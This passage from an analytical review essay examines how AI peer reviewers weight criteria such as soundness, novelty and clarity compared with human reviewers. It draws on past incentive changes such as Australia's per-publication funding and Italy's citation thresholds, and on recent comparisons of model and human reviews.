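The weights human reviewers give to different criteria are a useful comparison only if they stay reasonably steady. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six AI-generated ideas and the same human-written idea, which participants didn't know would be repeated. They rated each idea's overall quality from 0 to 10 and scored eight narrower qualities, such as originality and clarity.

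The two overall ratings that each participant gave the repeated idea agreed only moderately (0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement). One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that the change was more than noise. By contrast, the relative weights of the eight scores, which Zhang and colleagues inferred from how the scores predicted overall quality, stayed stable between rounds.

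Calling the change in ratings "drift" overstates it. The average rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant, so most of the instability may be noise. A study of 63 people over a few weeks could also miss a modest change in weights.

The weights for a whole conference look fairly stable from year to year. Kitch and Shah got similar results for ICLR in 2025 and 2026, and *Certification under Cheap Generation* found only weak evidence that reviewers had changed how they combined their scores. But many reviewers now use AI tools, so recent conference data may not be a purely human baseline. The NIH and IJCAI data are older and avoid that problem.

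### Why human weights are not a correct standard

Noothigattu and colleagues had to choose their method by its formal properties because peer review has no independent record of which papers deserved acceptance. The rule they learned describes what a community of reviewers prefers, and the community could be wrong even if the weights it gives to criteria are stable.

Lee also uses "commensuration bias" to describe weighting criteria in ways that work against the goals of science, even when every reviewer shares the same weights. One example is journals' preference for new, statistically significant results. In a survey that Lee cites, 72% of social science editors considered new effects more important than successful replications. Authors who expect journals to reject null results often don't submit them, so the published evidence exaggerates the size of effects. Grant reviewers, by contrast,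 give innovation little weight, even though funding agencies say they want it.

The weight reviewers give each criterion also depends on how much money is available. Lee cites a comparison of Norwegian grant programmes in which reviewers and programme officers gave more consideration to novelty when the programme could fund a larger share of proposals. There may also be no neutral way to combine the criteria. In *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review*, Heesen (2022) uses social choice theory, the study of how to combine separate rankings or preferences, to argue that grant reviewers often cannot avoid commensuration bias.

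An AI reviewer that weights criteria differently from human reviewers would therefore change researchers' incentives, but not necessarily for the worse. More weight on soundness could help at a journal that neglects replications and null results, since these can be sound, but could do harm at a funder whose reviewers already mark down the most novel proposals.

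## Past changes in evaluation rules and how researchers responded

Governments, funders and journals have changed what they reward before, and some of those changes show how researchers react. These cases test the middle of the chain, where researchers notice a new standard and adjust their presentation, methods or questions. Australia began to pay universities for each publication. Italy made promotion depend on citations, some journals began to accept papers before the results existed, and an American medical charity gave scientists more time and freedom than NIH did. NIH has also offered money for work on topics it chose, which gives some idea of how much money it takes to get researchers to switch topics.

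Most of the disputes about these cases are over what researchers would have done anyway.

### Australia's payments for publications

The Australian government distributes part of universities' research money by formula. Universities began reporting their publications in 1993, and the formula counted them from 1995. In *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, Butler (2004) calculated that a publication earned a university A$761 in 1996, A$1,089 in 2000 and A$3,307 in 2002. An article in *Nature* earned the same as one in an obscure journal. Universities often passed the money on to departments or individuals, according to Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (2003).

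Butler divided the journals in the Science Citation Index, a large database of papers, into quarters by how often their papers were cited. The table shows how much Australian universities' share of the papers in each quarter changed before and after the new rule.

| Journals, by citations per paper | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
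| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

The best evidence that the formula mattered comes from organisations it did not cover. Australian hospitals, government agencies and the national science agency, CSIRO, show no turning point in the same period. University output rose in every field. Newly created universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers grew no faster than before.

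The figures do not show that researchers did more research. Researchers could have split one study into several papers, or sent papers they would have written anyway to journals in the database. The government's auditors accepted any journal in the database as peer reviewed, while universities had to prove that other journals were. An article that would once have gone to a journal outside the database would then look like new output.

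Butler also made a stronger claim, about quality. *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (Butler, 2003) reports that Australia's share of the world's papers rose by 25%, while its citation impact fell from sixth to tenth among 11 rich countries. In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) repeated the analysis with longer time series and found the opposite, that the quality of Australian research had risen along with its quantity. They concluded that if the funding rule had any effect on quality, it was a good one. Butler replied that they had misunderstood the Australian context. The same journal published a commentary on the disagreement, Martin's *When social scientists disagree* (2017).

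Other evidence doesn't settle the matter. A 2017 analysis of three Australian universities by Xin Gu and Karen Blackmore, summarised in the newsletter Campus Morning Mail, found that publication rates rose without any fall in the status of the journals. But three universities may not represent the whole country, and a long rise in quality could have many causes besides the formula. Both sides agree that Australia's share of papers grew. It is still unclear whether researchers produced the extra papers instead of better ones, as the multitask model would predict if time spent on quantity leaves less for quality.

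It is also unclear how much a rule that rewards quality would have helped. From 1989, Spain paid researchers a salary bonus for articles in roughly the top third of journals in their field. Butler notes that output there also rose above its long-term trend, but in Spain the government wanted that increase. Norway took quality into account in its publication counts, and one study judged its system better than Australia's. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, a reply to that study, argues that the study's evidence supports the opposite conclusion.

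The Australian government came to share some of Butler's doubts. In 1999 it said that counting publications had probably increased their number at the expense of quality, and it proposed to drop the count. The universities objected, and the count stayed. More than half of them were earning more than the nominal 10% of their main formula grant from publications.

### Italy's citation thresholds

Italian academics who want to become associate or full professors first need national accreditation. Under rules published in June 2012, candidates in the sciences generally had to beat the median professor at the rank they sought on two of three measures: number of articles, number of citations and h-index. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The rules counted self-citations, so candidates could raise their citation count and h-index by citing their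 own earlier papers.

Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for citation gaming across Italy as a whole. They defined a country's "inwardness" as the percentage of its citations that come from papers with at least one author from the same country. This captures both self-citation and colleagues in the same country agreeing to cite each other. Between 2000 and 2008, Italy's inwardness rose by 1.8 percentage points, close to the average of 1.2 for a group of 11 rich countries. Between 2008 and 2016, it rose by 8.3 points, compared with an average of 4.0 for the group and 5.5 for Germany, which had the next largest rise. Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields.

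The acceleration began around 2010, before the rules existed. Baccini and colleagues have a reasonable explanation. They assign each citation to the year the cited paper was published, so a researcher who cites a 2010 paper in 2013 raises the figure for 2010.

Their measure has other problems, though. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, point out that if an Italian and an American write a paper together, the measure counts a citation from any other American paper as an Italian self-citation. This probably doesn't explain the rise, because Italy's rate of international collaboration was low and stable. A more serious objection is that Italy's inwardness also rose more than any other country's in economics and the humanities, where accreditation did not depend on citations. Either the incentive spread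 through other channels, such as the national research assessment, which also used citations, or something else raised inwardness.

Abramo and colleagues followed 15,037 professors in the fields where citations counted, defining a self-citation narrowly as an author citing their own work. The average rose from 1.74 self-citations per paper in 2008–2012 to 2.00 in 2013–2017, or about one extra for every four papers. After adjusting for factors such as the number of earlier papers a professor could cite, they estimated the increase at 9.5%, though it varied with how much each group had to gain.

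| Professors, by position after the 2012 round | Reason to want more citations | Increase in self-citation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant or associate, not accredited | Needed them for promotion | 15.0% |
| Assistant, accredited as associate | Might later seek a full professorship | 4.2% |
| Associate, accredited as full | None for accreditation | 3.3% |
| Full | Needed them only to sit on accreditation committees | 9.9% |

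The first group had the strongest incentive and changed the most, but the other groups' changes matched their incentives less well. Full professors had little to gain, yet their self-citation rate rose more than twice as fast as that of accredited assistant professors, who still had a promotion ahead of them. The incentive raised self-citation in the first group by about 11% if the accredited associates show what would have happened without it, or by about 5% if the full professors do. The accredited groups had also cited themselves more than the others before 2013, which left them less room to increase.

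Some of the increase may not be gaming, because authors who know that citations count may become more careful about crediting their own relevant earlier work. In the raw data, 41% of professors did not increase their self-citation rate, and Abramo and colleagues considered the jump anomalous for only 22 of the 14,259.

D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, studied about 2,300 Italians on a list of the world's most cited scientists and concluded that self-citation was not a significant problem among them. About 2% of these Italians cited themselves at least as often as others cited them, compared with 0.2–0.6% in five other countries. But highly cited scientists clear the thresholds easily, so they are the wrong group in which to look for a response to the rules. Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues (2019), in *Self-citations as strategic response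 to the use of metrics for career decisions*, found the increase in self-citation among those who could benefit most: assistant and associate professors, and scientists with relatively few citations. Neal and Schanzenbach found a similar pattern in Chicago's schools, where a cut-off mattered little to pupils far from it.

Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, examined 50 countries and found that self-citation fell over time in most of them. Twelve had anomalous trends, including Italy, Indonesia, Russia and Saudi Arabia, and all twelve had direct or indirect incentives for citations. But Baccini and Petrovich identified the anomalous countries first and then reconstructed their policies. A stronger test would start from every country with such incentives and count how many showed no anomaly.

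It seems likely that Italian researchers responded to the rules, but that the typical response was small. These studies measured reference lists, so we can't tell from them whether anyone chose a different research question because of the thresholds.

### Registered Reports

Australia and Italy added a reward for something easy to count, whereas Registered Reports remove a reward for positive results, meaning those that support the authors' hypothesis. Authors submit their question and planned methods before they collect the data. If the reviewers approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, so a positive result has almost no effect on whether the paper is published.

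*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

This very large gap has several possible causes. Some of the null results in Registered Reports would probably otherwise have gone unpublished. Researchers who have committed to a plan also have less opportunity to try different analyses until one gives a positive result. The first cause changes only which results get published, while the second changes how researchers do their studies.

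The two groups of papers also tested different sorts of hypotheses. Authors choose whether to submit a Registered Report, and may do so when they doubt an effect is real. Of the 71 Registered Reports, 41 were replications, compared with only 4 of the 152 ordinary papers. Replications don't account for most of the gap, because only half of the 30 Registered Reports that tested something new found support for their first hypothesis, still far below the 96% for ordinary papers. We can't say how much of the remaining difference comes from authors saving their riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, because nobody assigned papers to the format at random.

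### Longer grants and tolerance of failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder of biomedical research, supports scientists for several years at a time, lets them change course, and is fairly forgiving at the first renewal. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have shorter review cycles and deliverables set in advance, and the NIH is much less forgiving of failure at renewal.

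*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH funding. Because HHMI does not choose investigators at random, the paper gave more weight to NIH scientists who resembled them and compared how each group's output changed over time. It estimated that HHMI funding increased a scientist's publications by 39%, and their publications among the most cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also moved into new lines of research.

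HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least cited paper from before their appointment. If HHMI had only picked scientists who were about to do well, we would not expect more of these failures. An increase in both successes and failures fits better with scientists taking more risks, as we would expect from Gross and Bergstrom's argument when a funder stops punishing failure.

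Even so, HHMI may have spotted promise that the researchers could not see in publication records. The blog Nintil calls the effect "huge, perhaps too good to be true" and expresses doubt that the model would work beyond a narrow elite. Azoulay has also said it is unclear how well the model would scale. HHMI's support combines time, money, freedom and prestige, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

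In a survey experiment, *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham presented academics with hypothetical grants whose size and length varied at random, and asked how each would affect their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not professors without tenure. The effects on research strategy were small, and Myers and Tham concluded that the design of a grant matters more for who applies than for what the winners do. People may misjudge how they would use a real grant. But random assignment means the results can't be due to funders choosing researchers who would have done well anyway, and the effect looks much smaller once that possibility is removed.

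### The price of a new topic

HHMI investigators were free to change direction, but moving scientists towards a topic the funder has chosen is expensive. Myers estimated from NIH's targeted competitions that a 30% change of direction cost about $4 million.

Targeted funding may still be worth its high price, because Myers also found that the scientists who pursued these grants may be productive enough to offset it.

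For comparison, suppose that AI reviewers favoured a neighbouring topic enough to raise a proposal's chance of winning a $2 million grant by five percentage points. The expected gain from moving there would be $100,000, or one-fortieth of $4 million. If the cost of moving were proportional to the distance moved, that would pay for a shift of less than 1%. Small shifts probably cost less than this implies, since most scientists could adjust a project slightly without buying new equipment or learning a new technique. Even so, a modest change in reviewers' weights seems unlikely to move an established scientist very far.

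This could understate the effect for two reasons. First, a targeted competition happens once, but a lasting change in reviewing would affect every proposal a scientist writes. Second, Myers's figures describe people who already have a specialism. New doctoral students have invested much less in any topic, so a field could change direction through its newcomers while its senior members keep working on the same topics.

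### How the responses compare

The cases measure different things, so their sizes can't go on one scale. The speed and the kind of response are easier to compare.

| Change | What researchers could do about it | What happened | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia pays per publication | Submit more papers, or choose other journals | Share of papers rose by 15–100%, depending on the journals | Within a few years |
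| Italy sets citation thresholds | Add references to their own work | About 10% more self-citation per paper | Within a year |
| Journals accept papers before results | Commit to a plan and report any result | 44% positive results, against 96% elsewhere | As soon as a journal used the format |
| HHMI tolerates early failure | Try riskier projects | More hits, more flops and new directions | Over several years |
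| NIH funds chosen topics | Move towards the topic | Mainly drew scientists who were already close | Winners' shift faded after four to five years |

Researchers generally change quickly when the change takes little effort. Adding a self-citation takes seconds, and Abramo and colleagues found a jump in self-citations in 2013, the first full year after Italy published its rules. The Australian increase came when a paper was worth only around A$1,000 to a university, which is tiny compared with what it takes to move a scientist to another topic. That comparison is rough, because the Australian money came on top of ordinary career rewards for publishing and usually reached the researcher only indirectly.

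Part of this pattern may come from what is easy to measure. Databases record papers and citations, so a study of a new rule will usually find changes in those. If a scientist dropped a risky idea because of the Australian formula, Butler's data would not show it. These cases are good evidence that incentives affect paper and citation counts, but much weaker evidence that they don't affect research questions and methods.

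### What carries over to AI reviewers

The Australian and Italian rules were public and exact, so an Australian university could calculate the value of an article and an Italian candidate could look up how many citations they needed. The weight an AI reviewer actually gives each criterion is not written down anywhere, and its developer may not know it either. This should slow researchers' response. But authors who have access to the same model, or a similar one, can give it several drafts and compare the scores before they submit, whereas Italian candidates had to wait for their new papers to come out before the extra citations counted.

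Unlike a publication count, an AI reviewer's assessment depends on the paper's contents. If the reviewer can tell a real control experiment from a sentence that merely mentions one, authors can't satisfy it as easily as Italian professors could meet a citation threshold. If it can't, the Italian case is a fairly close match, because rewording a methods section takes little more effort than adding a reference. Which precedent fits best therefore depends on $r$, how closely the AI's impression of a criterion follows the real quality.

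HHMI and Registered Reports are poorer guides to the effects of AI reviewers. HHMI changed how long scientists had and what happened if they failed, and an AI reviewer changes neither. Reviewers of Registered Reports decide without seeing the results, but an AI reviewer given a finished paper sees them, so a preference for positive results could survive however the AI weights soundness and novelty.

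How researchers respond also depends on how widely a change applies. The Australian formula applied to every university at once, and the Italian thresholds applied across the sciences. AI reviewers currently supplement human ones at only some venues, so a researcher who submits to several has less reason to adjust to any one of them, unless the venues' AI reviewers share the same preferences.

Researchers' response to AI reviewers will also be harder to measure. Butler could compare the years before and after a rule changed on a known date, as could Abramo and colleagues. Butler could also check the results against hospitals and agencies that the rule did not cover. But many reviewers started using language models without telling anyone, and authors began writing with them at around the same time. If methods sections now sound more rigorous, that could be a response to AI reviewers or simply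 the way the models write.

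## Controlled comparisons of AI and human evaluators

Researchers give AI and human reviewers the same papers or proposals to find out whether the two weight the criteria differently. Most of these comparisons measure emphasis by sorting the points in each review by topic and counting them. A few come closer to measuring effective weight by checking whether an AI's scores rise with the quality of the work.

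### What AI reviews talk about

The most detailed evidence on emphasis comes from outdated models. In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) had eight of them, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, review almost 700 papers that ICLR had rejected. Another model then labelled every strength and weakness as concerning validity (their term for soundness), novelty, clarity or impact. Its labels agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample of papers.

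All eight models concentrated on validity in both their praise and their criticism. Human experts divided their points more evenly among validity, novelty and clarity. The models praised novelty but rarely criticised a lack of it, even though ICLR had rejected every paper in the sample. They also wrote little about how well a paper dealt with earlier research, which human experts did criticise.

A reviewer who finds almost every paper novel can't reward the papers that really are novel, so $r$ for novelty would be low. But topic counts can't confirm this, because they don't measure whether the models gave more praise to more original papers.

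The comparison may also exaggerate the difference. The human points came from the area chairs' summaries, filled out with detail from the individual reviews, while the AI points came from a single AI review. Area chairs write down the reasons that mattered for the decision. If they tend to keep complaints about novelty and drop complaints about a missing experiment, human reviewers will seem to care more about novelty than they do.

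That objection doesn't apply to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, which found a similar split when it compared GPT-5-mini's reviews with the full human reviews of 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. More recently, in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) review 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, and grouped the criticisms by theme.

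| Comparison | AI reviewers | Stressed more by AI reviewers | Stressed more by human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and five others | Validity | Lack of novelty, treatment of earlier research |
| *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* | GPT-5-mini | Empirical rigor, technical implementation | Novelty of the study design, clarity |
| Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | Too few comparisons with existing methods | Computing cost |

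A paper that compares its new method with too few existing ones has a soundness problem, because readers can't tell whether the method is an improvement. The emphasis on soundness therefore seems to have lasted from GPT-4o to the models of early 2026.

It is less clear that newer models still neglect novelty. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez switched off web search so that the models could not look up what had happened to the papers. This also stopped the models from looking up earlier work, which human reviewers can do. Novelty is hard to judge from memory, and an AI reviewer that can search might find an earlier result that makes a paper redundant.

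Models also differ in how technical their reviews are. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, had five models review 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers and checked how many reviews engaged with the papers' mathematics. GPT-5 did so in 76% of its reviews, human reviewers in 43%, Google's small Gemma model in 33% and DeepSeek-V3 in 29%.

### Rigor without the field's norms

The comparisons above all cover machine learning papers, mostly with models that saw only the text. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro the pre-review versions of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, in the physical, biological and health sciences. The models could also run code, read the authors' data and software, and search the web. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual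 criticisms from the AI reviews and the journals' own reviews.

The ratings measure the quality of the criticisms, not their emphasis or effective weight. The scientists judged 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 82–86% for the three models. The models' correct criticisms were more often important. For GPT-5.2, 60% of all criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer.

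Part of the AI reviewers' lead may come from their instructions. Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers wrote almost nine on average. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter test for the models, but it should also raise the average importance of the models' criticisms, because a reviewer limited to five leaves out minor points such as typos.

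The scientists' written comments give more detail on what the models look for. The most common praise, in 45 of 132 positive comments, was for statistical and methodological rigor. In another 28, scientists praised the models for inspecting the authors' code. One expert called this impressive and admitted rarely doing it. The most common complaint, in 54 of 260 negative comments, was that a model lacked knowledge of what is normal in the field. In another 46, scientists complained of demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

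In one case, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. That was true, but the expert explained that such details stay inside CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and that journals don't expect authors to release them. If reviews like this affected decisions, physicists would have a reason to document and release more than their colleagues ask for. Some people would welcome that, but the change in how the field works would have come from outside it.

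### Whether AI scores follow quality

*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) comes closest to testing the effective weight of each criterion. Finance journals keep their reviews confidential, so Lu and colleagues compared an AI's scores with what the journals eventually published.

Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o papers from leading US finance meetings held in 2024, after the model's training data ended. It reviewed each paper four times, scoring originality, significance, correctness and exposition, and then the paper as a whole. The researchers checked which of 276 papers appeared in one of the top three finance journals within two years. They later repeated the test with GPT-5. The table shows how the odds of publication changed when a score was one standard deviation higher, after allowing for the authors' reputations.

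| AI's score for | GPT-4o: odds multiplied by | GPT-5: odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Exposition | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Originality | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Significance | 0.9 | 1.5 |

For originality, these results fit the case of a high $v$ and a low $r$. GPT-4o's overall score was correlated with all four separate scores, at 0.48 to 0.62, so papers it scored as more original tended to get higher overall scores. But its originality scores had no relation to whether papers were published. If the journals recognise originality, the effective weight of real originality was close to zero, and an author would have gained more by raising the model's originality score than by doing more original work.

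The test is indirect, because publication depends on more than originality and journals make mistakes. Programme committees had also already selected these papers for prestigious meetings. If the committees had screened out unoriginal work, the remaining papers would have differed less in originality, leaving less of a difference to detect.

The sample is also small, with only 18 of the 276 papers reaching a top-three journal. Lu and colleagues conclude that models "can check whether research is right, but not whether it matters", but for GPT-5 the difference between correctness (2.0) and significance (1.5) could easily be due to chance. A separate test on 41 accounting papers, five of which reached a top journal, again found that correctness predicted publication. Originality also had a positive coefficient in that test, but it was not statistically significant. There is therefore better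 evidence that AI scores for correctness carry some information than that scores for originality and significance carry none.

### Telling excellent papers from good ones

Novelty and significance probably matter most among papers that are already sound. Most papers accepted at ICLR get a poster, and a few get a talk. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's sample, the median human rating was 4.0 for rejected papers, 5.3 for posters and 6.5 for talks. The corresponding medians were 4, 6 and 6 for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 6, 8 and 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models had higher medians for accepted papers than for rejected ones, but the same median for talks and posters.

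Human reviewers had an unfair advantage in this test. ICLR's decisions depend partly on their ratings, so the ratings and decisions are bound to agree. Each paper's human score was also an average over several reviewers, which allows finer distinctions than a single AI rating.

A test with prize-winning papers avoids the first problem. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models released between February and November 2026 rate papers on ICLR's new scale from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). The papers included 24 that had won awards at leading conferences in 2025 and 2026, and Guo left out any that a model recognised. GPT-6 Astra rated 18 of the remaining 20 at 1 or 2, on the reject side of the scale, and GPT-6.1 Sol did the same for 16 of 20.

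Guo also asked the models where each paper would rank among all submissions. GPT-6.1 Sol's median estimate was just above the middle for both award winners and ordinary ICLR submissions. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the winners slightly higher, at the 51st percentile against the 45th for ordinary submissions. Gemini 4 Argon distinguished the two groups much better, ranking winners at the 77th percentile and ordinary submissions at the 58th.

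The two GPT models gave almost no credit for whatever the award committees saw in these papers. This is evidence about the effective weight of a criterion, but it doesn't identify which one. The winners may have stood out for originality, importance or the quality of their experiments, and committees can also be wrong.

### Narrow scores and changing verdicts

AI reviewers can give almost every paper the same score. In Żurawicki and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3 gave 93% of papers an 8 out of 10 when it had only the conference's guidelines to work from. Most models in the study also gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5 was an exception, with ratings spread much like human ones. Adding it to a panel of ICLR reviewers barely changed the panel's agreement (0.36 with it, 0.34 without).

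Newer models still use a narrow range of scores. Guo's twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers of the same papers did so in 60 of 72.

Newer AI models are less generous reviewers than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of Guo's main sample on the accept side of the scale. For Opus 5.5, released in September, the figure was 12%. Google's models changed almost as sharply, from 79% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to between 8% and 33% for three versions of Gemini 4. Among human reviews, 31% were on the accept side. Larger samples of randomly chosen submissions also showed drops, of 52 and 53 points. Studies that found AI reviewers lenient, including Verma's tests of older OpenAI models, are therefore a poor guide to current models.

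Guo's results on ranking are more stable. On a set of 57 papers, the two Claude models' estimated rankings had a correlation of 0.73, even though their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. Much like the first two reviewers in the first section's table, the models had similar preferences but differed in generosity. Two runs of the same model agreed more closely, at 0.87 to 0.94, so the new version's preferences had also changed somewhat. Among OpenAI's models, agreement between versions ranged from 0.80 down to 0.10 for the Luna line. At least with the Claude models, a change of version would affect a venue that ranks papers much less than one with a fixed bar.

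Ranking also recovers information that compressed ratings lose. Guo measured how often a model placed a randomly chosen accepted paper from ICLR 2026 above a rejected one. GPT-6.1 Sol did so 49% of the time by its ratings, no better than chance, but 66% by its percentile estimates. For Gemini 4 Argon the figures were 84% and 92%. The models may have remembered some of these decisions, so Guo also used submissions to ICLR 2027 that had no decision yet. On these, Opus 5.5's estimates correlated at 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, while a third human reviewer correlated with that average at 0.23. The model's advantage could just about be luck, but these results show no sign that it ranks papers worse than a person would.

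The same model can give authors a strong or a weak incentive to do better work, depending on whether the venue asks it for a rating or a rank.

### How criticism becomes a score

What a reviewer emphasises would affect incentives more if the content of a critique determined the score. Guo tested this with two critiques of the same paper, each written by a different version of a model. Guo removed all scores and recommendations, then had each version rate both critiques without seeing the paper.

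Replacing the older version's critique with the newer version's lowered the share of papers on the accept side by 35 percentage points for Claude Opus and 51 for Gemini. The drop for Opus was also 35 points when GPT-6.1 Sol did the rating. Harsher wording explained part of the Opus drop, which shrank to 24 points when the critiques were rewritten to keep each technical point but remove the evaluative language. The rewritten critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for the newer version and 12 for the older one.

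So the number of problems that reviews raise can sway a reader who scores the paper from them. If most of those problems concern soundness, soundness could count for more in the score. However, the readers in Guo's experiment were language models, and an experienced area chair might skim 27 weaknesses and decide that only two matter.

### Do AI reviewers agree with each other?

Authors find it hard to learn what human reviewers want, because the reviewers disagree so much. AI reviewers' criteria might be easier to learn. Kim and colleagues compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. When both reviewers were human, about 3% of these pairs were the same criticism of the same thing. When both were AI models from different companies, 21% were.

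Some of that gap arises because the AI reviews were shorter. If a quarter of each reviewer's points have a match in the other's review, two reviews with nine points each match on about 3% of all possible pairs, and two reviews with four points each match on about 6%. The AI reviewers' figure is still more than three times that 6%.

One AI review covered 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as the 26% covered by a second human review. All three AI models together covered only 46%. Adding one AI reviewer to a panel therefore brings in a new perspective, but a second and third would largely repeat the first.

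Human reviewers' individual tastes partly cancel out over a career of submissions, so no single taste has much influence on what a scientist does. If models from different companies all favour extra control experiments, scientists will meet that preference at every venue that uses AI, and they will notice it sooner. Overlapping criticisms don't prove that the models weigh criteria the same way, though. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's study, Gemini gave systematically higher ratings than the other two models.

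### The dispute over which reviews are better

Some researchers compare the usefulness of AI and human reviews without examining the criteria behind them. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) used 124 papers that academics had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts for detailed comments on drafts. Of the academics who answered a survey, 88% rated the human reviews they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews blind, and former journal editors judged a sample of them.

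The AI reviews did better than the human reviews on every criterion King and Worthington measured. They contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that AI criticisms were correct less often than those of the best human reviewer. King and Worthington used a newer model and papers from different fields, and the two teams used different methods to decide what counted as an error.

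The bioinformatician Heng Li disputes the result in *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026). Li objects to having one AI judge another, since models tend to produce similar reasoning. Li also doubts that the editors could assess a review's scientific depth without studying the paper as closely as its authors or reviewers had. Li cites another study, by Lemberger and colleagues, in which authors preferred human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness.

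King and Worthington anticipated part of this. They used a judge from a different company, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to see whether style explained the preference, and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. But *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) gives some reason to distrust AI judges in general. Its AI judge scored reviews by GPT and Qwen models close to the maximum on most qualities, far above human reviews. It scored reviews by a Llama model no higher than human ones, so it was not simply favouring AI text. Scores so close to the maximum are of little use for measuring how good the best reviews are.

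Even if King and Worthington are right, their experiment doesn't measure emphasis or effective weight. The rapidPeer service tells its reviewers to help the author rather than focus on whether a journal should accept the paper. King and Worthington also say they did not measure whether authors' revisions improved their papers, or what would happen if everyone switched to AI reviewing.

Li's other objection is that no study has tested AI reviews under the rule, normal at journals, that authors must answer every point a reviewer makes. Li has seen an AI review with more than thirty points. This objection bears more directly on incentives, because under such a rule a reviewer's emphasis creates work for authors even if it doesn't affect the decision. If an AI reviewer asks for ten more checks of a paper's robustness, the authors have to run them or explain why not. After a few such rounds, they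 might well build the checks into their next study from the start.

### Proposals

Evidence about grant proposals is thinner, and the clearest result concerns presentation. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues) compared one-page plans for eight research projects devised by experts. For each project, a human researcher and three AI assistants each wrote a plan from the same title, background and goal. Four physicists, all co-authors of the paper, scored the 32 plans without being told who had written them, as did Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5.

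The human reviewers gave AI-written and human-written plans the same average score, 3.5 out of 5. Both AI reviewers scored the AI-written plans about a point higher. The table shows the average gap for each of the four qualities they scored.

| Quality | AI-written plans' lead, human reviewers | AI-written plans' lead, AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Planning of resources and tools | 0.2 | 1.2 |
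| Suitability of methods | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risks | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The four plans in each set shared the same idea, so this experiment comes closer than most to changing one thing and measuring its effect on the score. It suggests that AI reviewers respond strongly to how completely and tidily a plan is set out, and that human reviewers hardly respond to this at all. An applicant could probably gain most of that point by having a model write the plan, without changing the science.

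The AI reviewers were not necessarily wrong, as they may have followed the scoring guide more literally than the physicists did. The guide gave top marks for naming the required data, software and computing power precisely, and AI-written plans tend to list tools exhaustively. Both AI reviewers gave their highest average score to ChatGPT's plans rather than to those from their own company's model.

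Eight projects is a small sample, and the AI-written plans outscored the human ones by the most where the human researcher had written a weak plan. Liu and colleagues also held the ideas fixed and did not score novelty, so their experiment can't show whether AI reviewers would favour safer or bolder proposals.

### Where an AI reviewer's weights come from

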